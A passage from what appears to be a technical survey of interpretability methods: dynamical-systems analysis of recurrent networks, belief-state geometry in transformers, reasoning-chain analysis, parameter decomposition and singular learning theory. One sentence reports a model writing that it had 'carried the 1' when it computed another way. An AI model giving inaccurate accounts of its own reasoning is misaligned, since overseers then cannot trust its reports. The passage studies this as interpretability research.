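This worry is strongest for goals that a model pursues by habit in familiar situations. A system that finds new routes to the same outcome when the old ones are blocked probably has to compare possible outcomes and represent the result internally. AlphaZero and Leela both explicitly estimate the chance of winning because their designers trained them to do so. A model that learned to plan without such training might represent its estimate in a form that is harder to find.

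Sandmann and colleagues' method suggests how to look for a tacit goal. A researcher can define the goal by the outcomes the model's choices favour, measure this preference over many situations, and then find the layers where the preference grows. But the researcher has to guess the goal in advance. For chess, Stockfish supplied a list of things a player might care about, but nobody has such a list for a language model.

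Finding an explicit goal wouldn't be enough to predict what a model will do either. Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela on the positions that would follow each move in the forgotten puzzles. In 97% of these puzzles, Leela rated the position after the right move above the position after the wrong move it had chosen.

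## Computation as movement through a space of states

Sandmann and colleagues measured and weakened Leela's preference for safe play without knowing which parts of the network implement it. Some neuroscientists think that good explanations of thinking don't need to name the parts. They treat the activity of a group of neurons at one moment as a point in a state space, with one dimension for each neuron, and describe a computation as the path this point takes. A network of 1,000 units has a 1,000-dimensional state space, but the path may be easy to understand if it stays close to a line or a plane.

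### Connected neurons or whole populations

Neuroscience has two competing views of how brains think, though researchers rarely state either one. The Sherringtonian view is named after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by working out which neurons connect to which. It likewise explains thinking by how individual neurons transform signals and pass them along specific connections. The Hopfieldian view is named after John Hopfield, who showed how a network of simple units can compute something together. It explains thinking as movement through a state space, or as the transformation of one space into another. This explanation doesn't depend on which neurons make up the population or how they are wired.

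The two views give different accounts of an experiment in which monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots is moving. On the Sherringtonian account, neurons in one brain area respond to motion, neurons in a second area add up this evidence, and the monkey moves its eyes when the total reaches a threshold. But many individual neurons in the second area don't add up evidence. The running total appears only when researchers combine the neurons' activity, so on the Hopfieldian account it is a property of the population.

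Supporters of the Hopfieldian view also cite a memory task in which monkeys had to remember two pictures in order. Activity in the prefrontal cortex varied along more independent dimensions on correct trials than on errors. The difference disappeared when the researchers removed the contribution of neurons that respond non-linearly to combinations of conditions. The number of dimensions is a property of the population of neurons, and it helps to explain the monkeys' mistakes.

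A more general argument is that any network of connected neurons can be described as moving through a state space, while some systems may have no useful neuron-by-neuron description. I find this argument less convincing, because a kind of description that fits every system doesn't by itself explain any of them.

The main objections to the Hopfieldian view are that single neurons often carry very specific information and that the brain has elaborate, specific wiring. Grid cells, for example, fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves. Hopfieldians reply that neurons and wiring explain the state space, and the state space explains the behaviour. This reply is coherent, but it makes the view hard to test, because any discovery about a single neuron can be treated as a fact about the lower level. Hopfieldians concede that they still need a theory of what movements through the state space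 compute.

Researchers have extended this disagreement to artificial networks. Circuit analysis resembles the Sherringtonian approach, while He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) trace representation engineering, which finds and edits a model's internal representations of concepts, to the Hopfieldian view. They recommend studying a system at several levels, and point out that a complete map of a worm's neurons and connections wasn't enough to explain its behaviour. Hu and colleagues want researchers to treat neurons, features, circuits, population geometry and dynamics as rival hypotheses about what explains a given behaviour. A researcher who finds structure at one level should check whether a neighbouring level explains the behaviour better.

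### Finding where a network stands still

Recurrent networks are the natural place to study dynamics, because they apply the same update at every step. According to Barez and colleagues, Jeffrey Elman was already tracing the paths of a small recurrent network's hidden states in 1991, as it read sentences word by word. Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, turned this kind of analysis into a general method with four steps:

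1. Write down the rule that gives the network's velocity at each state, $\dot{x} = F(x)$.
2. Find states where the network stands still or nearly so, by minimising $q(x) = \frac{1}{2}|F(x)|^2$, half the squared speed. The search starts many times, from states that the network visits in normal use.
3. Approximate the rule near each such state $x^*$ by a linear one, $F(x^* + \delta x) \approx F(x^*) + F'(x^*)\,\delta x$, where $\delta x$ is a small displacement and $F'$ is the matrix of partial derivatives.
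4. Compute the eigenvalues of that matrix. Each one describes what happens to a displacement in a particular direction. If it is negative, the displacement fades. If it is positive, the displacement grows, and if it is zero, the displacement persists. A pair of complex eigenvalues means that the state rotates.

A state with zero speed is a fixed point. If displacements from it shrink in every direction, it is an attractor, and nearby states move towards it. If they shrink in most directions but grow in a few, it is a saddle. Paths from a large region can approach a saddle and then move to one of two attractors.

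A network of two units is enough to show how this works. Each unit decays towards zero but also excites the other, and each can receive an input $u$:

$$\dot{x}_1 = -x_1 + x_2 + u_1, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1 - x_2 + u_2$$

Without input, $q = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, which is zero whenever the two units are equal. The fixed points therefore form a whole line. The matrix of derivatives is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

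and its eigenvalues are 0 in the direction (1, 1), along the line, and −2 in the direction (1, −1), across it. The network remembers movement along the line and forgets movement across it. Since the sum $x_1 + x_2$ changes only when there is input, it stores the total of all inputs so far:

| Event | State just afterwards | State after settling | Stored total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input of 4 to unit 1 | (4, 0) | (2, 2) | 4 |
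| Input of −2 to unit 2 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| Disturbance of +1 to unit 1 and −1 to unit 2 | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |

Researchers call such a line of stable fixed points a line attractor. This network keeps its memory because the excitation each unit gets from the other exactly balances its decay. Ablating one unit would be misleading. If we hold either unit at zero, the other decays and the memory disappears, so each unit looks like the place where the network stores the total. But if we copy unit 1 from a run that stores 8 into a run that stores 2, the state becomes (4, 1), settles at (2.5, 2.5) and stores 5, only halfway between the two.

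Training rarely produces an exact balance. With mutual excitation of 0.99 instead of 1, the eigenvalues become −0.01 and −1.99. The only fixed point is then (0, 0), but the state drifts along the line so slowly that the network still works as a memory for short tasks. For this reason, Sussillo and Barak look for slow points as well as fixed points.

### What the method finds in trained networks

Sussillo and Barak tried the method on a network of 1,000 units that had to remember the sign of the last pulse on each of three inputs. The network had an attractor for each of the eight combinations of signs. It had 26 fixed points in all, and most of the others were saddles between attractors. To check that the network uses the saddles, they varied the strength of a pulse. Stronger pulses brought the state closer to a saddle, until the state crossed into the neighbouring attractor. The explanation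 of the switch therefore refers to a location in state space, not to any particular unit.

In another network, which produced a sine wave at any of 51 requested frequencies, they found a fixed point in the middle of each oscillation. The eigenvalues at the fixed point predicted the frequency well, although the network's state never came near that point.

*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) argues that researchers choose subjectively which speeds count as "slow", and that no linear approximation can cover a region with several separate fixed points or the transitions between them. It also rejects linearising around slow points, which Sussillo and Barak allow if the linear term is larger than both the speed remaining at the slow point and the next term in the approximation. Sussillo and Barak tested this approach on a network that averaged the last two input pulses,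 by replacing the network at each moment with the linear system of the nearest slow point. The replacement stored the newest pulse with a mean squared error of 0.0067, but moved the previous pulse to its new place in memory less accurately, with an error of 0.074.

### A line of fixed points in a sentiment classifier

In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) studied networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. The hidden units were hard to interpret when plotted one at a time, but two or three directions captured about 90% of the variance in their joint activity, and roughly 500 approximate fixed points lay along a curve. Words like "amazing" pushed the state towards one end of the curve and words like "horrible" pushed it towards the other, while neutral words hardly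 moved it.

These networks update in discrete steps, so an eigenvalue of 1, instead of 0, means that a displacement persists. In the linear approximation, the effect of a word $x$ that comes $k$ tokens before the end of the review is

$$\sum_a \lambda_a^k\, r_a\, (\ell_a^{\top} J x)$$

Here $Jx$ is the word's immediate effect on the state, $\ell_a$ picks out how much of that effect goes into mode $a$, $r_a$ is the direction in which that mode moves the state, and $\lambda_a^k$ is the share that survives after $k$ tokens. The slowest mode lasted about 1,000 tokens, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0.999$, so a word 175 tokens from the end (the average length of a review) keeps 84% of its effect in that mode. The next two modes lasted about 100 tokens, so the same word would keep only 17% of its effect in them. The slowest mode moved the state along the curve of fixed points, so the networks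 were mostly counting good and bad words.

Counting words is enough to achieve most of the accuracy. A classifier that ignores word order scored 93.4% on Yelp reviews, compared with 95.1% for the main network in the study, and it beat all four recurrent architectures on IMDB film reviews. But the linear approximation was off by about 10% at each step, and these errors accumulated over a whole review, so the approximation classified much worse than the original network. The line also can't explain how a network handles "not bad".

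*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studies this in a toy task in which "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the next four. The trained network again had a line attractor. It also had faster modes near the states that these two words produce, which the study links to how each word's effect wears off.

Classifying text into more than two categories takes more dimensions. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes earlier findings that the attractors for $N$ categories form a shape with $N-1$ dimensions, such as a triangle for three. We would expect $N-1$ because only the differences between the categories' scores affect the answer.

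### Similar dynamics in networks with different geometry

A method that depends less on how a network implements its computation should give similar results for networks that do the same task in different ways. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, tested this with 2,880 networks for each of three tasks. They varied the architecture, activation function, network size and regularisation strength, and trained each combination from 30 random starting points.

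Researchers measured how well a linear map could align the activations of two networks. On this measure, the trained networks clustered by architecture and activation function, although they all did the same task well. In one comparison, trained and untrained networks with the same activation function were more alike than trained networks with different activation functions. A researcher could therefore mistake an effect of the architecture for evidence of a shared computation.

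For the three-pulse memory task, they then turned each network into a graph whose nodes were its fixed points and whose edges recorded where the state went after a small push away from each one. These graphs were very similar across architectures. The networks were less alike on a task that required adding up one noisy input while ignoring another. All the architectures approximated a line attractor, but the simplest one used a single slow mode while the others used many, and the arrangement of the fixed points depended on the activation function.

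The method can compare only networks with the same number of fixed points, so the comparison excluded the rest, less than 10% of the total. This makes the networks look a little more alike than they are. Even so, the dynamics varied much less than the geometry, so an explanation based on fixed points is more likely to carry over to a new network than one based on a list of units or directions.

### Belief states

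A transformer has different weights in each layer, so it has no single update rule whose fixed points we could look for. It still has to keep track of something as it reads. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, predicted what this should be from the process that generates the text. They used hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a token at each move. Someone who knows such a process but can't see its current state can assign a probability to each state and update these probabilities after each token. The list of probabilities is a belief state. If $\eta$ is the current one, then after token $x$ it becomes

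$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where $T^{(x)}$ contains the probabilities of emitting $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples repeats the pattern 0, 1, random digit. Its three hidden states are "about to emit 0", "about to emit 1" and "about to emit a random digit":

| Text so far | P(0 next) state | P(1 next) state | P(random next) state | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Chance that the one after is 1 |
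|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next digit but different predictions for the digit after that. A network that has to predict every digit well should therefore represent them distinctly.

When a process has three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle. The possible belief states of one such process, Mess3, form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on text from Mess3, then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the belief states. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal. A map fitted on only 20% of the data still worked on the rest. When the researchers shuffled which text belonged to which belief state, the mapped activations collapsed to the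 centre of the triangle, so the linear map couldn't have created the pattern by itself.

In a second process, many belief states give the same next-token prediction. Here the geometry appeared when the team concatenated the activations of all layers, but not in any single layer, so a search for one layer that contains the belief state would have failed. A map from all layers has more inputs and will fit somewhat better anyway, but distances between the mapped points matched distances between belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than they matched differences in next-token prediction ($R^2 = 0.31$).

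These experiments used processes with three to five hidden states and at most three tokens. Shai and colleagues showed that the belief states can be read from the activations, but they didn't test whether the model uses them or look for a circuit that updates them.

### How a transformer updates its beliefs

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, looked for that circuit in small transformers trained on Mess3. The exact update needs the previous belief before it can compute the next one. An attention head processes all earlier tokens together and can only add up what each contributes. The best it can do is

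$$\pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \big[ P(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi \big]$$

where $\pi$ is the belief before any text and $P(S_d \mid z_s)$ is what the token at position $s$, taken alone, implies about the current hidden state.

The trained models closely matched this formula. For each of the three tokens, the head adds a vector that points towards one corner of the triangle. Its attention to a token barely depends on which token it is and shrinks with distance, by a factor of 0.55 per position in one model. Attention produces a different fractal from the one for the exact beliefs, and the MLP block turns it into something close to the correct one. A researcher needs both the triangle and an analysis of the attention head and MLP block to see that the model takes a shortcut and then corrects it. Without the triangle, the head would seem only to attend to recent tokens.

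The number of belief dimensions could become a problem for larger models. If a process consists of five independent parts with three states each, it has $3^5 = 243$ joint states, and a belief about all of them needs 242 dimensions. Tracking each part separately takes only $5 \times 2 = 10$. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers on such a process, with each combination of the parts' outputs encoded as a single token. During training, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variance fell to about 10, and each part had its own subspace, perpendicular to the others. The main model's 120 dimensions were too few to hold the full joint belief, but a model with 480 dimensions gave similar results.

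The models began with a separate belief about each part of the process, even when the parts weren't quite independent, and this made their predictions worse. So a state space can be nearly decomposable too, although its parts are subspaces rather than heads or neurons. The researchers knew where to look for these subspaces because they had built the process.

Nobody can write down the hidden process behind ordinary English, so Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, added a known one. While a Gemma model generated text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated sparse autoencoder directions. At each token, the active direction had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise switched to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer on this text alone.

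A linear map from the new model's activations explained about half the variance in the ideal beliefs ($R^2 = 0.49$). Its top prediction was the active direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for an ideal observer with full knowledge of the process. But a control model, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven, reached an $R^2$ of 0.41. Most of the fit therefore comes from information about the current direction, and only a little from information about the ring.

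The average activations for the eight directions also seem to have a real but weak circular pattern. They first appeared to form a clear ring, partly because activations just after a switch still carry traces of the previous direction, which is always a neighbour. The clear ring disappeared when Jerpelea used only the text before the first switch, but a circle in the right order still explained 38% of the variance, more than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. We would expect about 29% from a random arrangement, because eight points vary in at most seven dimensions and a circle uses two of them.

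### Computation over many steps

Most circuit methods explain how a model produces one token, but models increasingly spread a computation over many steps. Looped models run the same block of layers several times before they produce a token. Some latent-reasoning models feed an activation vector back in as the next input without first converting it into a token. Other models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer.

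A looped model is effectively a recurrent network. If $e$ encodes the text and $h_k$ is the state after $k$ passes, then $h_{k+1} = F(h_k, e)$, and researchers can look for fixed points as in other recurrent networks. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues plotted the path of the state in a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters. The state settled at a fixed point for many tokens, but for others, including some digits in maths problems, it orbited or drifted steadily in one direction.

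The shape of a path doesn't show what the model computes along it. Wenquan Lu and colleagues looked for signs that the same model computes the intermediate results of arithmetic problems before the final answer, and found only limited evidence. What they could decode also depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method.

Loops also complicate patching. Suppose each pass halves the state's distance to a fixed point, and a patch after the first of ten passes moves the state by 8. After the tenth pass, the displacement is about 0.016. If the same patch is made after the ninth pass, the final displacement is 4. The measured importance of a component therefore depends on when the researcher patches it, and an early patch can have no visible effect even if the component was active throughout.

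In written reasoning, the text carries information from one step to the next, and the model usually picks each token partly at random. Researchers therefore have to compare distributions of outcomes. Paul Bogdan and colleagues did this in 2025, in research on what they call "thought anchors". They cut a chain of reasoning at a given sentence, let the model continue 100 times with that sentence and 100 times with a sentence of different meaning, and compared the final answers. They also blocked attention to a sentence and measured the effect on later ones. The sentences that mattered most were typically those in which the model planned or backtracked, rather than those in which it calculated.

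This method measures the effects of a sentence without assuming that the sentence accurately reports the model's internal computation. That is an advantage because such reports can be wrong: Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1 when it had added in another way. But the method doesn't show how the model came to write the sentence. The team also found attention heads that focus on a few earlier sentences, which could be a starting point for linking sentences to the internal computation.

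### Whether dynamics can explain without parts

Philosophers have argued about whether a dynamical model really explains anything if it doesn't mention parts. Their standard example is an experiment in which people move both index fingers from side to side in parallel, like windscreen wipers. If they speed up, their fingers suddenly switch to moving in mirror image. The Haken–Kelso–Bunz model describes this with a single variable, the phase difference $\phi$ between the fingers:

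$$\dot{\phi} = -a \sin\phi - 2b \sin 2\phi$$

Mirrored movement ($\phi = 0$) is always an attractor. At parallel movement ($\phi = 180°$), the eigenvalue is $a - 4b$. If $b$ falls relative to $a$ as the fingers speed up, parallel movement becomes unstable once $b < a/4$, because the eigenvalue is then positive. The model predicts the switch and has no terms for muscles or nerves.

David Kaplan and Carl Craver argued in 2011 that such a model describes the switch without explaining it, just as a barometer predicts storms without explaining them. On their view, a model explains a phenomenon only to the extent that its variables correspond to components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations in the mechanism.

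Michael Silberstein and Anthony Chemero argued in 2013 that some good explanations in neuroscience don't work by decomposition and localisation. When the behaviour of each part depends on the whole system, the explanation may have to refer to global properties, such as the system's dynamics or the pattern of its connections. They regard these explanations as genuine but not mechanistic.

For artificial networks, I think the gap between these positions is smaller than it looks. In the two-unit memory, the stored total is the sum of both units, so neither stores it alone. The account still meets Kaplan and Craver's requirement, because the eigenvalue of 0 follows from the weights and the balance between decay and excitation is an organisational feature of the mechanism. The account of the sentiment classifier also meets it, at least roughly, because Maheswaranathan and colleagues computed the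 modes from the network's update rule. Shai and colleagues' linear map of belief states didn't meet it until Piotrowski and colleagues found the attention heads that build those states.

Silberstein and Chemero are right that the dynamics can provide most of the explanation. Many different sets of weights produce a line attractor, and a researcher who knows that a network has one can predict which disturbances will die out without knowing the weights. To predict the effect of cutting a particular connection, however, the researcher needs to know the weights.

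### Linking paths to connections

Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, try to combine the two views by following signals along chains of connections. The strength of a single connection can be misleading. If an input excites two hidden units equally, and one raises the output while the other lowers it by the same amount, the four connections can all be strong even though the input has no effect on the output. In a recurrent network, a signal can also pass through the hidden units several times before reaching the output.

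To count all the routes, they put the input, hidden and output units into one weight matrix $W$. The matrix $W^k$ then contains the total strength of all routes with exactly $k$ connections, and they add these up for a text or signal of $L$ steps:

$$R = \sum_{k=2}^{L+1} \left(\frac{\alpha W}{\lambda_{\max}}\right)^k$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $W$, and $\alpha$ (0.8 in their experiments) gives longer routes less weight.

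The team trained small networks to average, add, subtract or multiply groups of noisy inputs. The part of $R$ that links inputs to outputs had correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 with the ideal solution, compared with only 0.03 to 0.24 for the weights between hidden units. The length of a route also indicates when a signal arrived, because earlier signals pass through the hidden units more times. When the useful signal came only at every other step, the expected pattern was clear for routes of 2, 4 and 6 connections and at most faint for the lengths in between.

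The comparison with the hidden weights isn't quite fair. Renumbering the hidden units would rearrange those weights without changing any route from input to output, so there was little reason for them to match. The formula also treats the network as linear. $R$ shows which inputs affect which outputs, and after how many steps, but it doesn't show what any hidden unit does.

The team got more direct evidence by training networks with a penalty on the total strength of routes instead of the size of individual weights. The best of these networks made smaller errors than the best networks trained with the usual penalty, despite having larger individual weights. At least in these tasks, weak routes were a better guide than small weights to what the network didn't need.

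## Parameters, training history and short descriptions as units of explanation

Training changes only a network's weights, so they are a natural place to look for its mechanisms. But a single weight is a poor unit of explanation, because a piece of knowledge can depend on many weights, each of which can also be involved in other knowledge. Parameter decomposition splits the whole set of weights into overlapping parts, each of which can include small portions of many neurons, heads and layers.

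### Splitting the weights into parts

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Write all the weights of a network as one long vector $\theta^*$. APD looks for vectors $P_1, \dots, P_C$ of the same length with three properties:

- They add up to $\theta^*$.
- On any one input, a few of them are enough to reproduce the network's output.
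- Each is simple, meaning that its matrices have low rank and it spans few layers.

Suppose one of these parts holds the knowledge that the sky is blue. Changing the weights along that vector should change the output on texts that call for this fact, and removing the part should make no difference on other texts.

For each batch of inputs, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output. It adds up the most important parts to get a reduced set of weights $\kappa(x)$, runs the network with those weights alone, and adjusts the parts to lower

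$$\Big\lVert \theta^* - \sum_c P_c \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha\, D\big(f_{\theta^*}(x), f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big) + \beta \sum_{c\ \text{active}} \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between the two outputs, $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ are the singular values of part $c$'s matrix in layer $l$, and $p$ lies between 0 and 1. The last term roughly counts the ranks in use. The three terms are a practical version of the minimum description length principle, under which the best description of some data is the shortest one.

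The earlier example of superposition, with three features 120 degrees apart in a plane, shows what APD should find. The matrix that stores the features is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}$$

and the network reads them back with $\text{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x)$. If only the first feature is active, a matrix that keeps the first column of $W$ and has zeros elsewhere gives the same output as $W$ itself. So the three columns are sensible parts, because they add up to $W$ and the network needs only one at a time. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix, could find at most two parts here, because $W$ has rank 2.

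In a trained network with five features in two dimensions, APD recovered the directions of the five columns almost exactly (mean cosine similarity 0.998), but made the columns about 11% too short. The researchers had to adjust the method for this network and describe its training there as brittle. They also trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. APD learned a part for each function, although some parts also helped compute a second one. When they divided the 50 neurons between two layers, the parts spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions.

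Parameter decomposition can also help with network B, which stores the sum and difference of two numbers, so ablating either neuron damages both outputs. One part consists of the two weights that read $x_1$ and the two that produce $y_1$, and the other consists of the remaining four weights. If we remove the first part and enter (4, 2), the hidden neurons become 2 and −2 and the output is (0, 2), the same output as when we ablate the first neuron of network A. So the same two parts exist in both networks, whatever their neurons store. But separating them is better by APD's criteria only if one of the numbers is often zero. If both numbers matter on every input, a single part that does everything is just as good.

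### A whole language model in rank-one parts

APD was too expensive for language models, partly because every part is as large as the network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) and its successor VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition) use smaller parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe VPD, which splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces $u_c v_c^{\top}$. Such a piece reads the activation along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. A second network predicts, for each token, how important each piece is, as a number $g_c$ from 0 to 1. The model then has to give nearly the same output with the weights

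$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

whatever values the $m_c$ take in that range. During training, VPD tries random values and also values that an adversary picks to do as much damage as possible. Further penalties keep the importances low and discourage pieces that are important on many tokens.

This test is much stricter than running a circuit with everything else switched off. Suppose one part adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. A circuit could leave both out because removing them together doesn't change the logit, but VPD has to count both as important because removing only one does. The test also excludes a trivial solution with one made-up part for each training example, because those parts would interfere with one another when several were active.

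Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the matrices that convert to and from tokens. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. One piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights produce attention to the previous token in several heads at once. Ablating the query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while ablating most other query pieces did little. A conventional circuit would assign this behaviour to a head that mostly attends to the previous token, but a list of heads would not show that the operation is shared across them.

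The decomposition is far from complete. With only the pieces of nonzero importance, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. An adversary given 20 steps to choose which unimportant pieces to remove changed the output moderately (a KL divergence of 0.83), but one given 320 steps changed it far more (40.2). Some of these failures may be harmless, since an adversary can combine many tiny interactions that no researcher would combine. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is needed for explanations of single inputs to combine into an explanation of the model.

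They also tried to edit the model by hand. One piece was active almost only at the start of emoticons, so they changed its output to make the model continue with "o". This worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples gave a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a participant expected the method to struggle with several circuits that are all active on every token. The previous-token pieces are close to this case, since they are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens.

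### Larger models, weaker conditions

By late 2026, researchers had applied parameter decomposition to an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen-3-8B, but only to one of its attention matrices. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) did this in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They tied each rank-one piece to a feature of the kind that sparse autoencoders find, and switched the piece on when that feature was active. They trained the pieces to reproduce the matrix's output instead of the whole model's. They also applied the method to all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small.

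In a test of whether the pieces were interpretable, a language model had to find the odd one out among four texts that activate a piece and one that doesn't. It succeeded 57% of the time on pieces from Qwen, compared with 22% for VPD and 20% for guessing. In GPT-2 small, the method split heads of the indirect object circuit into pieces. One piece of a duplicate token head responds to repeated names and feeds pieces in an S-inhibition head. Removing one query piece and one key piece from the S-inhibition head suppressed its usual attention pattern.

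But this method, which reached 8 billion parameters, no longer requires the pieces to add up to the original weights, or to be removable in any combination. Those two requirements most clearly separated parameter decomposition from methods based on activations. Cao and colleagues dropped both after finding that they had mixed or negative effects. An ordinary transcoder counts as a parameter decomposition by their definition, and it scored 60% on the same test in Qwen. But it did worse when they removed pieces from the weights and checked whether mainly the intended features changed.

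### The geometry of the trained weights

Another approach asks how tightly the data constrain the weights, and how this changes during training. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures it by the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the trained network's. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. Here are three networks with two weights, $u$ and $v$, measured from their trained values:

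| Extra loss | Region where it is below $\epsilon$ | $\lambda$ | Shrinkage of the region when $\epsilon$ falls 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2 + v^2$ | Disc | 1 | 10,000-fold |
| $(u+v)^2$ | Strip | 1/2 | 100-fold |
| $u^4$ | Strip | 1/4 | 10-fold |

In the second row, a rise in one weight can cancel a fall in the other, so the data determine only their sum. A low $\lambda$ means that many weight settings fit the data, and such solutions count as simpler in the theory. Among solutions with equal loss, Bayesian learning favours the one with the lowest $\lambda$, a principle that *Patterning* (2026) calls internal model selection. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian, so this principle explains at best approximately why a network learns one mechanism and not another.

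Researchers have used $\lambda$ to divide training into stages. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five for a small language model. The model first learns common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns that can have gaps. Heads that attend to the previous token form next, followed by induction heads. Researchers haven't identified what mainly changes in the fifth stage. Induction heads depend on the previous-token heads, so it makes sense that they form later. A circuit diagram of the finished model would show both kinds of head but not the order in which they formed.

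Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, connect heads to data with a measure called susceptibility:

$$\chi = -\text{Cov}(\phi_C,\ \Delta L)$$

The covariance is over small random changes to the weights. $\phi_C$ is the rise in overall loss when only the weights of head $C$ change, and $\Delta L$ is the loss on some new data, such as computer code, minus the loss on the original data. The same formula works for a single token. A head normally raises a token's probability if changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make that token less likely, and normally lowers it if those changes tend to make the token more likely.

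The researchers calculated susceptibilities for the 16 heads of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and looked for patterns across heads and tokens. This separated induction heads from heads that had learned fixed patterns, without anyone specifying those roles. The differences were subtle, since one pattern common to the heads in a layer accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The method offers a new kind of evidence about components, but its units of explanation are still attention heads.

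### Comparing geometry with a known circuit

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) were the first to test whether this geometry agrees with ordinary circuit analysis in a larger model, in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They used interventions to find a 26-component circuit for closing nested brackets in Pythia-1B, then measured the geometry of all 144 heads and MLP blocks at 154 points in training.

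In the final model, ablating components with a higher learning coefficient tended to do more damage (a rank correlation of 0.64). On brackets in natural text, for which the team hadn't identified a circuit, the correlation was only 0.16. During training, a component's importance also tended to change when the steepness of the loss around its weights changed (a correlation of 0.51). But this was mostly a trend across the whole model, since replacing each component's importance with the median over all components gave almost the same correlation (0.50).

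Ji and colleagues also used a more specific measure, which was how strongly the predictions respond to a small change in the scale of a component's output. Changes in this measure had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the effect of ablation, and once they took it into account, the steepness of the loss added almost nothing. The high correlation is less surprising because this measure is close to a very gentle ablation.

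The geometric measures didn't solve the problem of redundancy either. The eight heads in the first layer compensate for one another. The sum of their individual steepness values correlated with the sum of their separate ablation effects (0.71) but not with the effect of ablating them all together (0.03). Measures for pairs of components correlated only weakly with interactions (about 0.15).

### Learning mechanics

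*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader case for studying training. It proposes a "learning mechanics", modelled on physics, that would predict average properties of training, representations and final weights from first principles. It points to five kinds of progress: simplified networks that researchers can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, a better understanding of settings such as the learning rate, and regularities that recur across architectures and datasets.

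Linear networks are the best-known solvable case. Take a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, $a$ and $b$, and should learn to multiply by $s$. If both weights start equal and small, gradient descent in small steps makes their product $w = ab$ grow as

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = 2w(s - w)$$

Growth is slow at first, then rapid, then slow again as $w$ approaches $s$. Starting from $w = 0.001$, $w$ reaches half of $s$ after 3.5 units of time if $s = 1$, but after 11 if $s = 0.25$. A network that learns both patterns separately will therefore seem to go through two stages, learning the stronger pattern first, and no circuit in the trained network would explain this order.

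The theory has also had practical successes. For example, a suitable rule for how the learning rate should depend on a network's width lets engineers find a good rate on a small model and use it for a large one. But Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to be too low-level to explain meaning by itself. They compare it to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and want it to establish when interpretability's main assumptions hold. One of those assumptions is that features and circuits occupy particular subsets of components. This is still a research programme, and no theorem identifies which trained networks will satisfy that assumption.

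They also answer the objection that decades of work have failed to produce such a theory. Researchers now have far more successful networks to study and can record every weight and activation during training. This is a good reason to expect progress in understanding training, but a weaker reason to expect the results to make individual circuits easier to understand.

### Scoring explanations by length

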